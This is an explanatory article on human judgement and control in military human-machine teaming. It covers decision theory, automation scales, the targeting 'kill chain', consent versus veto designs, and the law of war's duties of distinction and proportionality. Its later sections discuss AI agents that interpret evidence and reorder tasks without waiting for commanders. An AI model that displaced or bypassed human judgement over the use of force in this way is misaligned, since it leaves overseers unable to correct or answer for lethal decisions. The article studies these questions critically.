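# Human judgement in military human-machine teaming

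## What are human-machine teaming, human judgement and human control?

In human-machine teaming, people and machines share a task and adapt to each other. Armed forces apply the term to different arrangements, such as a fighter pilot directing uncrewed aircraft, a planning staff using software that drafts plans, or an analyst checking images that an algorithm has flagged. People keep some part in deciding what force to use, and writers describe that part as human judgement or human control. Human judgement is a person's assessment of what should be done in a particular situation, which involves weighing values and uncertain facts. Human control is a person's ability to direct, limit, interrupt or stop what a machine does. The two often go together, but either can exist without the other.

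Suppose a warship is patrolling near a busy air route. Its radar picks up an aircraft 60 kilometres away, descending towards the ship and not answering the radio. At 250 metres a second, it will reach the ship in four minutes. The ship's software compares the aircraft's track and transponder signal with published flight schedules, and estimates a 90 per cent chance that the aircraft is attacking. The captain has to decide whether to shoot it down.

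Software that analyses information or recommends actions but leaves the decision to a person is a decision-support system. If a ship's captain selects an aircraft as the target and the ship's missile then engages only that target, the missile is a semi-autonomous weapon system. If the crew switches on defences that select and engage targets without further human intervention, the ship is using an autonomous weapon system.

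### Prediction and judgement

Much of the current discussion borrows a distinction from economics between prediction and judgement. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that machine learning makes prediction cheaper and so makes good data and clear judgement more valuable. Their earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), defines prediction as filling in missing information from the data at hand, so a 90 per cent estimate about an aircraft already in the air counts as a prediction. Judgement means specifying payoffs, or how good or bad each possible outcome would be. A decision needs both, along with data for the prediction and an action to carry out the choice.

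Goldfarb had worked on a formal version with the economists Ajay Agrawal and Joshua Gans. In *A Theory of Decision-Making and Artificial Intelligence*, a decision-maker chooses an action x from a set X. The payoff u(x, θ) depends on the action and on an uncertain state of the world, θ. A prediction s changes the probabilities of the possible states from F(θ) to F(θ|s), and the decision-maker then picks the x that gives the largest value of

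∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ|s).

The software improves F. Nothing in F determines u.

With only two options, to fire or to hold fire, the arithmetic for the ship is short. Let p be the probability that the aircraft is attacking, M the harm of holding fire against a real attacker, and F the harm of shooting down an innocent aircraft. (This F is a quantity of harm, not the probability distribution above.) Holding fire has an expected harm of pM and firing has one of (1 − p)F, so firing is the better choice only when

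p > F / (F + M).

A captain who thinks shooting down an airliner is as bad as failing to fire at an attacker should fire when an aircraft is more than 50 per cent likely to be hostile. Another captain, patrolling in peacetime with a last line of defence that would probably stop an attack anyway, might think the death of 200 passengers twenty times worse than missing an attacker. That captain's threshold is 20/21, or about 95 per cent. If the screen shows 90 per cent, the first captain would fire and the second would not.

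Better sensors would help. At 99 per cent both captains would fire, and their disagreement would end. But a better prediction does not determine which error is worse. A captain who rated the shootdown 200 times worse would need a little over 99.5 per cent, and so would still hold. The crew could also turn the ship, send another warning or wait thirty seconds for a clearer picture, and someone must weigh the drawbacks of each. Even perfect knowledge can leave the decision open. If the software established beyond doubt that the aircraft belonged to a hostile neighbour and was making a low pass only to frighten the crew, someone would still have to decide whether to tolerate that, and the decision would depend on orders and politics.

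The economists' sense of judgement is narrower than the ordinary one, which also covers a captain's decision about whether to believe the machine's prediction. An officer who remembers that the airline changed its timetable last week has a reason to discount the 90 per cent, whatever the payoffs. Goldfarb and Lindsay allow for this, and expect that even junior personnel will have to assess whether the data behind a prediction are reliable. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) goes further and treats the machine itself as something an experienced person can judge without seeing its inner workings.

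People can sometimes decide the payoffs in advance. If a crew can state exactly when the ship should fire, for example at any object flying towards it just above the waves and faster than sound, a machine can apply that one judgement to many later cases. Goldfarb and Lindsay's 2020 essay sorts military tasks by how well people can define the judgement beforehand and by how much data the machine has.

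| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgement** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgement** | Human-machine teaming (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

The supersonic sea-skimmer belongs in the top row and the silent aircraft near an air route in the bottom row. The aircraft's column depends on how much information the ship's sensors can gather in four minutes.

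Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude from this that greater reliance on AI will make people more important in war. As AI makes prediction easier, they expect demand for human judgement to rise, just as cheaper bread increases demand for butter. They also note that earlier waves of military automation tended to shift human work to other parts of the decision without removing it. Their conclusion is a forecast rather than a measured result, and it depends on machines remaining poor substitutes for judgement. If software came to weigh outcomes as well as officers do, it could supply the judgement too, and the economic argument would no longer hold. One could still argue that the people who answer for a killing should decide what would justify it, but that is a claim about authority and doesn't depend on the economics.

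### Judgement and control

Suppose now that the ship's defences fire automatically unless an officer presses a cancel button. The officer has control, because they can stop any engagement. But they came on watch a minute ago and know nothing about the radio calls or the air route. The screen shows only a red symbol and a ten-second countdown, so their decision whether to cancel is close to a guess.

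The captain of another ship uses the time available. The crew repeats the warnings and checks the timetable, and someone asks what an airliner would be doing at that height. The captain concludes that the aircraft is attacking and launches a missile that has no abort command. Ten seconds later, a voice on the radio gives an airline's call sign. The captain judged carefully on the facts known at the time, but cannot use the new information to stop the missile. This limitation is not unusual, as gunners have never been able to recall a shell either.

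Some definitions of control are wide enough to take in part of what judgement needs. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, describe six dimensions that a NATO research team drew up:

- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action (plans that assign forces, weapons, routes and timing to a task)
- the ability to change what the system does
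- time to decide and step in
- understanding of the situation
- understanding of the system
- the ability to predict how the system will behave

Each is a matter of degree. The officer with the cancel button has a good deal of the second but very little of the third and fourth. Boardman and McNeish, of the British defence ministry's science laboratory, would therefore worry that this control is "nominal", meaning that the designers included a person mainly to satisfy a policy and gave them little real say. The proposed standard of meaningful human control is meant to rule out such cases, while US policy calls for human judgement over the use of force.

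Military writers also describe the human role by its position relative to a loop. With a person in the loop, the machine acts only after that person approves. With a person on the loop, it acts unless the person stops it. With the person out of the loop, it acts without waiting for approval or intervention. These terms describe when the machine waits for a person, but not whether anyone has thought about the case. Someone in the loop can approve every request without reading it, while someone out of the loop may have judged a whole class of cases beforehand by limiting the machine to certain hours, areas and kinds of target.

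Boardman and McNeish point out that such advance limits may be the only workable form of control when an enemy jams communications, an attack comes too fast for a person to react, or there are more systems than people can watch. But whoever sets the limits has to anticipate the moral and legal complications that a person on the spot would have noticed, such as an airliner with a broken radio.

### Where the idea of teaming came from

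Doubts about how well people supervise machines are older than the "loop" terms. In 1951, ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University reported to a US government board on the future of air traffic control. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues), raised the possibility that people are extremely poor monitors of machines, and that the monitoring might be better left to machines. The chairman of the sponsoring committee expected readers to dispute this.

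The report is famous for a list of eleven statements about what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints it in full. According to the list, machines were ahead in speed, force, repetitive work, deductive reasoning and doing many things at once. People were ahead in detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large memory and reasoning inductively. The last entry on the human side was the "ability to exercise judgment". Fitts's group compared people only with "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what later ones would do. Computers have long since caught up on several of the human entries, including pattern recognition.

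Later critics objected to the form of the list more than to its entries. The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected the idea that designers can divide work according to fixed strengths of people and computers. They argued that automating one part of a job changes the rest of it, often in ways nobody planned, and that designers should instead ask how to make machines "team players". De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough theory that captures the main regularity, that designers automate what machines do better. The two positions are partly compatible. The list helps to explain why the ship has software to estimate threats, and the critics add that the software changes the captain's job.

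J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who moved into computing, had by then described a closer partnership. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed that people set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers do the routine work in between. Licklider had recorded his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, through tasks such as searching, calculating and plotting graphs. He gave the example of a commander who formulates a problem today, sits with a programmer tomorrow and receives twenty feet of printed numbers next week, after the battle is over. SAGE, the US air-defence computer system, was already suggesting courses of action. Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He cited an estimate that machines alone would be doing much military thinking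 by 1980, which left perhaps fifteen years for the symbiosis, though he said it might be ten or 500.

Human-machine teaming became part of US grand strategy in the 2010s, when Bob Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, promoted a "Third Offset". An offset strategy tries to cancel an opponent's advantage, usually in numbers, with something the opponent cannot easily match. The first two relied on nuclear weapons and then precision weapons. Pairing people with intelligent machines was central to the third.

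The UK Ministry of Defence predicted in *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018) that advantage would go to the force with the most effective human-machine teams, not automatically to the one with the newest algorithm. Its leading example was a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. This is weak evidence for a forecast about war, and the ministry weakened it further by adding in a footnote that by 2018 the program AlphaZero had taught itself to play chess at the highest level in four hours, with no human partner.

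The ministry's better argument was that rules for reading context are hard to write down. A soldier clearing a building, for example, has to tell a combatant from a child who has picked up a gun. The ministry concluded that assessing risk would "remain a human responsibility". Like Fitts and Licklider, it limited its claim, stating that its assumptions would no longer hold if artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do everything a human brain can, came near. The details of teaming also stayed unsettled, and six years later Walker and Smeddle (2024), in *Decision-making*, a paper for the same ministry's doctrine centre, were still asking how human-machine teams make decisions.

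### Teammate or tool

Critics of this language doubt that there is a team at all. In *What, Why and When?*, Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024) adopt a sociological definition, under which members of a human-AI team depend on one another in pursuit of a common goal, change roles as the work goes on, share their intentions and their understanding of the situation, and trust each other. They point out that the British ministry's wording, "the effective integration of humans, artificial intelligence… and robotics", also covers a common case from recent wars, in which an operator flies a drone, software on it recognises a target, and artillery destroys the target. They argue that this is only people using equipment, and that the term has no analytical use if every such case counts as a team. They place existing systems on a scale from tool to team. Project Maven, the US programme whose algorithms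 flag objects in surveillance footage, is near the tool end. Uncrewed aircraft that fly with crewed fighters are closer to the team end but still don't qualify as team members.

The dispute over terminology matters in practice because a crew that thinks of its software as a colleague may credit it with a human officer's understanding. A human officer who told the captain "90 per cent" would presumably also mention anything odd about the aircraft, and would understand what was at stake.

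By contrast, *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) defines a team by a feedback loop in which the person's instructions shape what the machine does, and what the machine finds on its own changes what the person does next. Artillery doesn't meet this definition because it generates no information or behaviour that its crew must take into account. The ship's software does meet it, but an ordinary radar set arguably does too, so the definition may be too broad.

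*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) makes a more persuasive case because it starts from what goes wrong when people treat an opaque, adaptive system as a mere artefact. Wood proposes that they think of themselves as handlers, like people who work with dogs. A handler cannot inspect a dog's reasoning or predict everything it will do, and so has to learn its habits and limits by working with it. The handler is also responsible for what the dog does, which addresses the concern that calling machines teammates lets people shift the blame. Wood stresses that trust has several parts. A targeting system may find and hit vehicles very reliably but take no account of the civilians beside them, so reliability alone is a poor reason to trust it. He acknowledges that machines differ from animals in many ways, and offers the comparison as a starting point towards the eventual aim of genuine collaboration.

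Rickli and colleagues also report that a human-factors specialist objected to their standard, saying that machines are too unlike people for human teams to be a useful yardstick. Some of their case also rested on the technology of early 2024. They quoted a requirement that a machine teammate take part in at least some of the steps of solving a problem, such as proposing solutions, making plans and acting on them. AI agents now do this routinely in civilian work. It is much harder to establish whether such an agent shares a goal with anyone, which is what matters under the sociological definition. The looser sense of teaming, in which people and machines divide a task and adjust to each other, does not depend on whether the machine shares a goal. The ship's crew and its software can be a team in that sense even though the captain alone is accountable for the missile.

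## Where in a decision does human judgement enter?

A decision to use force involves several functions, and designers can automate each to a different degree. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. On the warship near the air route, the radar gathers information and the software analyses it to produce the 90 per cent estimate. The captain chooses whether to fire, and the missile's guidance system carries out the choice. Calling the whole ship "automated" or "manual" would be misleading, because three of the functions are highly automated while choosing an action involves almost no automation.

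Within each function, automation can range from none to complete. For choosing and acting, Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-level scale that Sheridan had helped to devise in the 1970s:

1. The computer offers no help.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if a person approves.
6. It gives a person a limited time to veto, then acts.
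7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for that.
10. It does everything and ignores the person.

Level 5 corresponds to a person in the loop and level 6 to a person on the loop. The scale fits gathering and analysing information less well. Software that only suggests a target is at level 4, but if it has also hidden half the radar contacts as clutter, it has already determined which objects the captain will consider.

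### From find to assess

Armed forces divide the work differently. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists six steps in the "kill chain": find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. These correspond roughly to the four functions. The doctrine applies them to dynamic targeting, meaning attacks on targets that the day's plan did not include. The list goes back to October 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), this phrase became an unofficial slogan, and "engage" and "assess" were added later.

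| Step | Work | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| **Find** | Sensors detect a possible target, guided by the commander's priorities | Gathering |
| **Fix** | Staff establish what and where it is, and whether it is worth attacking | Gathering, analysing |
| **Track** | Sensors follow it, and staff update how long it will stay exposed | Gathering, analysing |
| **Target** | Staff check legal and other restrictions, match weapons to the target and obtain approval | Analysing, choosing |
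| **Engage** | Someone confirms that the target is hostile and orders the attack, and an operator carries it out | Choosing, carrying out |
| **Assess** | Sensors and analysts establish what the attack did | Gathering, analysing |

Formal approval comes in the fourth step, but people make judgements well before that. A commander's priorities determine where sensors search, and the fix step includes deciding whether an object is "worthy of engagement". The doctrine also distinguishes between identifying whether an object is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type of platform it is and, where possible, what it intends. A database can help a great deal with identifying an aircraft's type, but less with judging intent, such as why a pilot is descending.

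Time pressure shortens these steps and makes them overlap. The U.S. Air Force notes that staff may have to complete targeting in minutes, and recommends working on several steps at once. An armed drone that detects its own target can find and fix it almost simultaneously, and may then attack without a lengthy approval process. This saves time by removing chances for someone to raise a doubt. In its doctrine, the Air Force accepts that faster decisions carry more risk and tells commanders to decide early how much risk is acceptable, so they make part of the judgement before anyone has seen the target.

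Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, recommend describing a weapon's autonomy separately for each step. They find it much less troubling when a person identifies a target and a machine tracks it than when a machine finds the target and a person tracks it. Both arrangements include a human, but in the second the human does the tracking, which needs the least judgement.

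### When a machine interprets the evidence

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) takes this concern further in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, arguing that AI agents built on large language models could displace most of the judgement before anyone receives a request for approval. Her main case is data fusion, which combines reports from many sensors into one picture. Older fusion software follows rules and priorities that its developers set in advance, whereas an agent can choose which sensor to trust, send a drone for another look, and decide whether the evidence is good enough or a person should see it first. In one of her examples, a commander says one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage. The agent finds that three cameras have picked up a little blue matching the hostage's clothing, and reports the most likely truck.

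Davidovic proposes that, at a minimum, human judgement must be one of the main explanations for why one target was hit and not another. She thinks the explanation often lies in the data fusion. If an agent interpreted the data, an officer's later approval explains little about the choice of target. She therefore concludes that militaries cannot justifiably use such agents for data fusion or battle management where lives are at stake.

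One objection is that developers and testers exercised their judgement before the system entered service. Davidovic replies that an agent breaks an order into sub-goals and revises them using its memory of earlier events, so neither the developers' intent nor the commander's can explain the result. A second objection is that people could supervise the agent as it works. She answers that only another AI system could keep up, and that this second system would also have to interpret the evidence.

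The objection that a person still makes the final decision is harder to dismiss. Commanders have always depended on analysts to choose what reaches them, and few would say that this made the commanders' approval meaningless. But the analysts were also people exercising judgement, and commanders could question them. How much is lost when an agent replaces the analyst probably depends on whether the officer has the access and time to look at the reports the agent set aside.

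The argument is also more about systems that armed forces want than about systems with a known record. Davidovic models her case on Lattice, a battle-management platform from the US company Anduril, and says there is no public evidence that a language model runs it. But in its AI strategy of January 2026, which she quotes, the US defence department calls for agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

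### What a person knows and can still change

A person can set limits before launch, approve a recommendation, supervise the system with a veto, or assess the result. At each later stage, the person tends to know more about the particular case but has less power to change the outcome.

*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, lists three widely accepted kinds of control. People can limit the weapon itself, for example by target type, limit where and when it operates, and interact with it during use. Suppose a commander sends out a drone that may attack only rocket launchers, in one valley, between two and three in the morning. The commander knows the purpose of the mission, the latest intelligence on the valley and how the drone performed in tests, but not which vehicles will be there. The commander can change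 any part of the plan or cancel it before launch, but can no longer intervene if the radio link fails after that.

Boardman and McNeish therefore suggest that a system should be required to give its users enough information to understand the situation it is likely to face when it acts unsupervised. Tight limits on area and time make this easier, because a commander can forecast who will be in one valley over an hour much better than who will be in a province over a week. People can also set in advance the conditions under which the drone must abort.

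If the drone instead has to ask for approval, its operator sees a particular vehicle, and perhaps someone standing beside it. The operator can approve, refuse, wait or ask for another angle, but will probably not think about a vehicle that the software never displayed. Puscas points out that a remote operator's sensory connection to the machine depends on the interface, so a poor display limits the operator's judgement as well as their control. The U.S. Air Force recommends delegating engagement authority to the command post that has the best picture of the situation and can communicate directly with the weapon's operators.

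A supervisor with a veto may have the same information, but has to object before time runs out. They can use facts that the planners lacked, such as that a bus has just entered the valley.

By the time of the assessment, people may know that the "launcher" was a lorry carrying pipes. They cannot undo the strike, but they can call off the next one or narrow the limits. For fleeting targets, the Air Force wants a quick assessment so that staff can recommend whether to attack again. Boardman and McNeish want a broader debrief that also covers how people used the system and lets them report losing control of it. They consider the debrief especially important after developers retrain a model or a force takes it somewhere new.

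### Consent, veto and eight tracks

A machine that acts only with a person's consent can look almost identical on a screen to one that acts unless a person vetoes it. If the person runs out of time to respond, the first machine does not act, but the second does.

Suppose a ship's radar is following eight approaching objects, called tracks, and the crew has 60 seconds to deal with them. One officer needs 15 seconds to review each track, and so reviews four. If the system needs the officer's consent to engage a track, it doesn't engage the other four, but if it engages any track the officer doesn't veto, it engages those four unreviewed.

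Now suppose that one of the eight tracks is friendly, that the officer takes them in random order, and that a review always gives the right answer. The officer reaches only four of the eight, so the chance that the friendly track goes unreviewed is 4/8, or 50 per cent. Under veto, the ship shoots down the friendly aircraft half the time. Under consent it never does, but it leaves an average of 4 × 7/8 = 3.5 attackers unengaged.

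Whether consent or veto is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Let M again be the harm of failing to fire at an attacker and F the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft. The expected harm is 3.5M under consent and 0.5F under veto, so veto is better only if F is less than seven times M. The threshold for the single aircraft, p > F / (F + M), gives the same answer, since any unreviewed track has a 7/8 chance of being hostile. Whoever sets the default before the ship sails is judging how F compares with M, perhaps without realising it.

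A second officer working at the same speed solves the problem if the two split the list, because together they can review all eight tracks. If each instead picks four at random without telling the other, the chance that both miss the friendly track is ½ × ½, or 25 per cent. Similarly, the U.S. Air Force prefers a single team for all dynamic targets because separate teams can become isolated and share less information.

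Limits set beforehand can also help. Suppose the commander has barred the system from engaging anything in a corridor reserved for returning aircraft, and three of the eight tracks are in it. The officer reviews four of the other five. If the friendly pilot has kept to the corridor, the ship cannot fire at that aircraft or at the two attackers there. If the friendly aircraft is equally likely to be any of the eight tracks, the chance that the ship engages it without review is 5/8 × 1/5, or 12.5 per cent.

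The officer might also use the results of the early reviews. Suppose the crew knows that exactly one track is friendly. If the officer finds it among the first four, the rest must be hostile, and the officer could release the system against all of them at once. If the first four are all hostile, the friendly track is among the rest, and the officer can hold fire on those, leaving three attackers unengaged. Each case happens half the time, so the average number of unengaged attackers falls from 3.5 to 1.5, with no risk to the friendly aircraft. But this requires a control for approving a whole group, which a system that requires separate consent for each track doesn't have.

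| Arrangement | Attackers unengaged, on average | Chance of engaging the friendly track |
|---|---|---|
| Consent, one officer | 3.5 | 0% |
| Consent, with group release | 1.5 | 0% |
| Veto, one officer | 0 | 50% |
| Veto, two officers choosing at random | 0 | 25% |
| Veto, two officers splitting the list | 0 | 0% |
| Veto, corridor barred, friendly inside it | 2 | 0% |
| Veto, corridor barred, friendly equally likely to be any track | 2.6 | 12.5% |

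These figures apply only if every review is correct. If an officer with 15 seconds recognises a friendly aircraft only 80 per cent of the time, the chance that a single officer lets the ship engage it rises to 60 per cent under veto and 10 per cent under consent. Both chances would be higher still if officers accepted the machine's label too readily, which psychologists call automation bias.

The software could also put doubtful tracks first instead of ordering them at random. If the friendly track is then among the first four nine times out of ten, the risk under veto with perfect reviews falls to 10 per cent. The software's ranking would then determine which tracks receive any human judgement, which is Davidovic's concern on a small scale.

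### Calling plays

Another way to save time is to give the person fewer and larger choices. In play calling, the person picks a prepared tactic and the machine fills in the details. The name comes from American football, where a few words tell the whole team which rehearsed pattern to run. Someone supervising several drones might call "search the valley", and the software would assign the aircraft, routes and sensors. With more time, the supervisor could rule out a route, insist on a particular aircraft or tell the software to prioritise saving fuel over speed.

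Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested the idea in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, using RoboFlag, a simulated game in which two teams of robots try to capture each other's flag. In three experiments, participants supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents, using plays, point-by-point manual control or both. The flexible interface improved performance, which is decent evidence that one person can direct eight robots in this way. But it is much weaker evidence about judgement over force, because no participant had to notice that a play was wrong for a street with civilians in it.

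In play calling, some of the judgement belongs to the people who wrote and tested the play, and the rest to the person who decides that it suits the situation. The caller knows the range of things the machines might do but not exactly what they will do, and some of the details matter morally. For example, a route may cross a town, or the software may choose a larger weapon than the caller had in mind. A pilot directing armed drones would face the same difficulty.

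Language-model agents would remove the fixed list of plays. In another of Davidovic's examples, a commander orders an agent to "maintain air superiority over sector 7". The agent splits this into watching the airspace, identifying threats and arranging interceptions, and reorders those tasks when a new radar track appears, without waiting for the commander. She notes that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize in January 2026 for software that lets people command autonomous vehicles in plain language instead of through menus. Menus are slower, but a crew can rehearse every play on one, whereas a plain-language order may produce a plan nobody has seen before. Software could perhaps translate the order into a tested play and show it to the commander before acting, though this would give up some flexibility.

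### Designing for mutual dependence

Consent, veto and play calling all specify when the person gets to choose. Coactive design, an approach in robotics, starts instead from how the person and the machine depend on each other throughout the task. Each must be able to see what the other is doing and why (observability), plan around the other (predictability) and influence what the other does (directability). On the ship, the officer could see which data made track six look hostile, know that the system will engage the nearest track first, and tell it to leave track six until last. The software could prompt the officer to review track six early because two sensors disagree about it.

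*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) turns this way of thinking into fourteen rules of thumb for designers. The rules cover detecting events, making sense of them, adapting, shifting between perspectives and coordinating. The researchers drew on a review of 120 articles and revised the rules after two rounds of feedback. Eight practitioners used an early version to evaluate five designs, and another thirteen then rated two technologies each.

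It is also useful to rate displays by how assertive they are. At the bottom of the scale, the technology shows nothing, or shows information without marking any of it as important. Further up it highlights, recommends or interrupts, and at the top it blocks the user's work or takes over. Jalaeian and colleagues advise using as little assertiveness as the task needs, because a forceful but misleading prompt can make people perform much worse. They class any software that filters data or draws an inference as at least moderately assertive. This captures an influence that the ten-level scale tends to miss. For example, a red symbol on the captain's screen pushes the decision one way, even though the captain makes it.

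Under Jalaeian and colleagues' rule that machines should defer to people, people must be able to override the machine, and the design should also help them break away from its influence when it is wrong. They cite the Boeing 737 Max, which crashed twice, killing 346 people, after its automation kept pushing the nose down as the pilots fought to regain control.

Another rule requires people to have time to step in and to be able to do the task without relying entirely on the automation. The officer with eight tracks has 60 seconds to do 120 seconds of reviewing, and so would bear responsibility for engagements that nobody in that position could control. But missile defence may never satisfy this rule, because navies automated it when crews proved too slow. The remedies in that case are to add reviewers and set better limits beforehand.

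Other rules address failures that are harder to notice. A display should always show which mode the machine is in and what would make it switch, since a crew that believes the system needs consent when it is in veto mode will think that doing nothing is safe. It should also help people notice when the machine's model of the situation is wrong, because the machine often cannot detect this itself. Designers can help by showing the data the machine used beside what else is known. For example, an officer who remembers that an airline changed its timetable last week can use that knowledge much more easily if the screen shows that the estimate relied on the old timetable.

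The practitioners' feedback helped make the rules clearer, but it doesn't show that displays built on them improve decisions, and Jalaeian and colleagues call for tests in practice. Explanations also take time to read, and Puscas warns that adding them can make an interface complex enough to compromise control. If explanations lengthened each review from 15 seconds to 20 without making it more accurate, the officer would review three tracks instead of four, and the chance that nobody reviewed the friendly one would rise from 50 to 62.5 per cent.

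## What does the law of war require people to judge?

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, limits whom armed forces may attack and how much harm they may do to civilians. Its main rules on attacks are in *Additional Protocol I*, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined. The rules place duties on people, so a crew that uses software to find or rank targets must still assess whether a target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and whether that harm can be reduced.

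### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Under Article 48, the parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians except while they are taking a direct part in hostilities. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction or capture would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A tank nearly always qualifies. A hotel qualifies while troops are staying in it, and a civilian lorry while it is carrying soldiers to the front.

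Whether a person may be attacked often depends on something no sensor can detect, such as their intent. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and advises states on it, gives an example in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them still may not be attacked, but one who steals them to help the enemy is taking part in hostilities. The two would look the same on camera. Soldiers must also spare an enemy who is surrendering, and states disagree about whether a white flag means surrender or only a wish to talk.

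The treaty requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt. The US military adopted a similar duty in July 2023. According to the Department of Defense announcement, *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, military personnel must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

Article 51 also contains the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both sides of the comparison are forecasts, so whether an attack is proportionate depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect at the time, not on how many people died. According to the ICRC, the harm includes foreseeable indirect effects, such as the effects of losing critical infrastructure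 in a city. The advantage has to be substantial and fairly close, which excludes speculative gains.

Article 57 adds precautions. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, and in particular they must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective
- choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it
- refrain from launching a disproportionate attack
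- cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive
- warn civilians in advance, unless circumstances do not permit
- choose the least dangerous target for civilians when several would give a similar advantage

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A captain with four minutes can check less than a staff with four days, but must still do the checks that are possible in four minutes.

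### Why a casualty estimate does not settle proportionality

Suppose an enemy rocket launcher is beside a house. Software that analyses footage and phone signals estimates a 70 per cent chance that the house is empty and a 30 per cent chance that ten civilians are inside. If a strike would kill everyone in the house, the expected number of civilian deaths is 0.3 × 10 = 3.

On Monday the launcher is fully loaded with rockets, and the commander expects it to fire at dawn on a friendly battalion crossing a river. By Thursday the battalion is across and the launcher has run out of rockets. The launcher is still a military objective, and destroying it is still expected to kill three people. But destroying it would now achieve much less, so those deaths may be excessive even if they were not on Monday.

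The law also does not specify how many civilian lives a safe river crossing is worth. Two conscientious commanders could disagree about Monday even if they had footage showing ten people inside, just as the two ship captains disagreed about when to fire.

An attack can also satisfy the proportionality rule and still be unlawful. If the launcher's crew moves it to open ground at 2 a.m. every day, the commander can wait until then and still protect the battalion. Firing at midnight would breach the duty to minimise civilian harm, even if the three expected civilian deaths would not be excessive.

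A commander could write down part of this judgement in advance, for example by letting staff attack launchers whenever the expected deaths are below a set number. This works as long as the launchers' value to the enemy stays roughly the same. By Thursday that value has changed and the number is out of date, but the staff will notice only if someone is thinking about the battle as well as the estimate of deaths.

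### Whether people can delegate these judgements

The ICRC argues that people remain accountable for legal determinations that "cannot be delegated to machine processes". Article 57 is addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and only people can hold legal duties. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but a person has to determine whether the attack is lawful and whether the machine's contribution is good enough for that purpose.

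An autonomous weapon makes the assessment harder because its user does not know what will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC concludes that before users switch the weapon on, they must assess every strike it might make across the whole area and period of use. They can do this only if they tightly limit the targets, area and duration. The ICRC also holds that the attack begins at activation, because this is the last point when a person can make the assessment.

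Opponents of this position also start from the premise that the law binds people. Under the Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, distinction and proportionality are duties of the people who use a weapon, so the weapon itself does not have to determine whether its target is lawful. On this reading, people may use any otherwise lawful weapon whose effects they can foresee well enough. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL*, similarly separated weapons that are unlawful in themselves from unlawful uses of lawful weapons. A rifle, for example, is a lawful weapon even though a soldier could fire it at a civilian. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) likewise argues that distinction mainly regulates how people use weapons.

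The law professor Eric Talbot Jensen takes a more radical view in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020). He argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to do it, and that machines may one day do it as well as people or better. He wants the legal standard to be the "best application possible" of the law, whether a person or a machine applies it. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that there is "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system". Ney valued human control as a means of protecting civilians.

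The drafting history does not settle the matter. During the treaty negotiations, several delegations, including the Swiss, worried that the phrase "those who plan or decide" might burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors. According to a 1987 commentary that Jensen quotes, most delegations wanted one provision for every situation, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide the fate of civilians. The delegates were arguing about rank and assumed that the deciders would be human. It is hard to infer from that assumption whether they would have allowed anything else.

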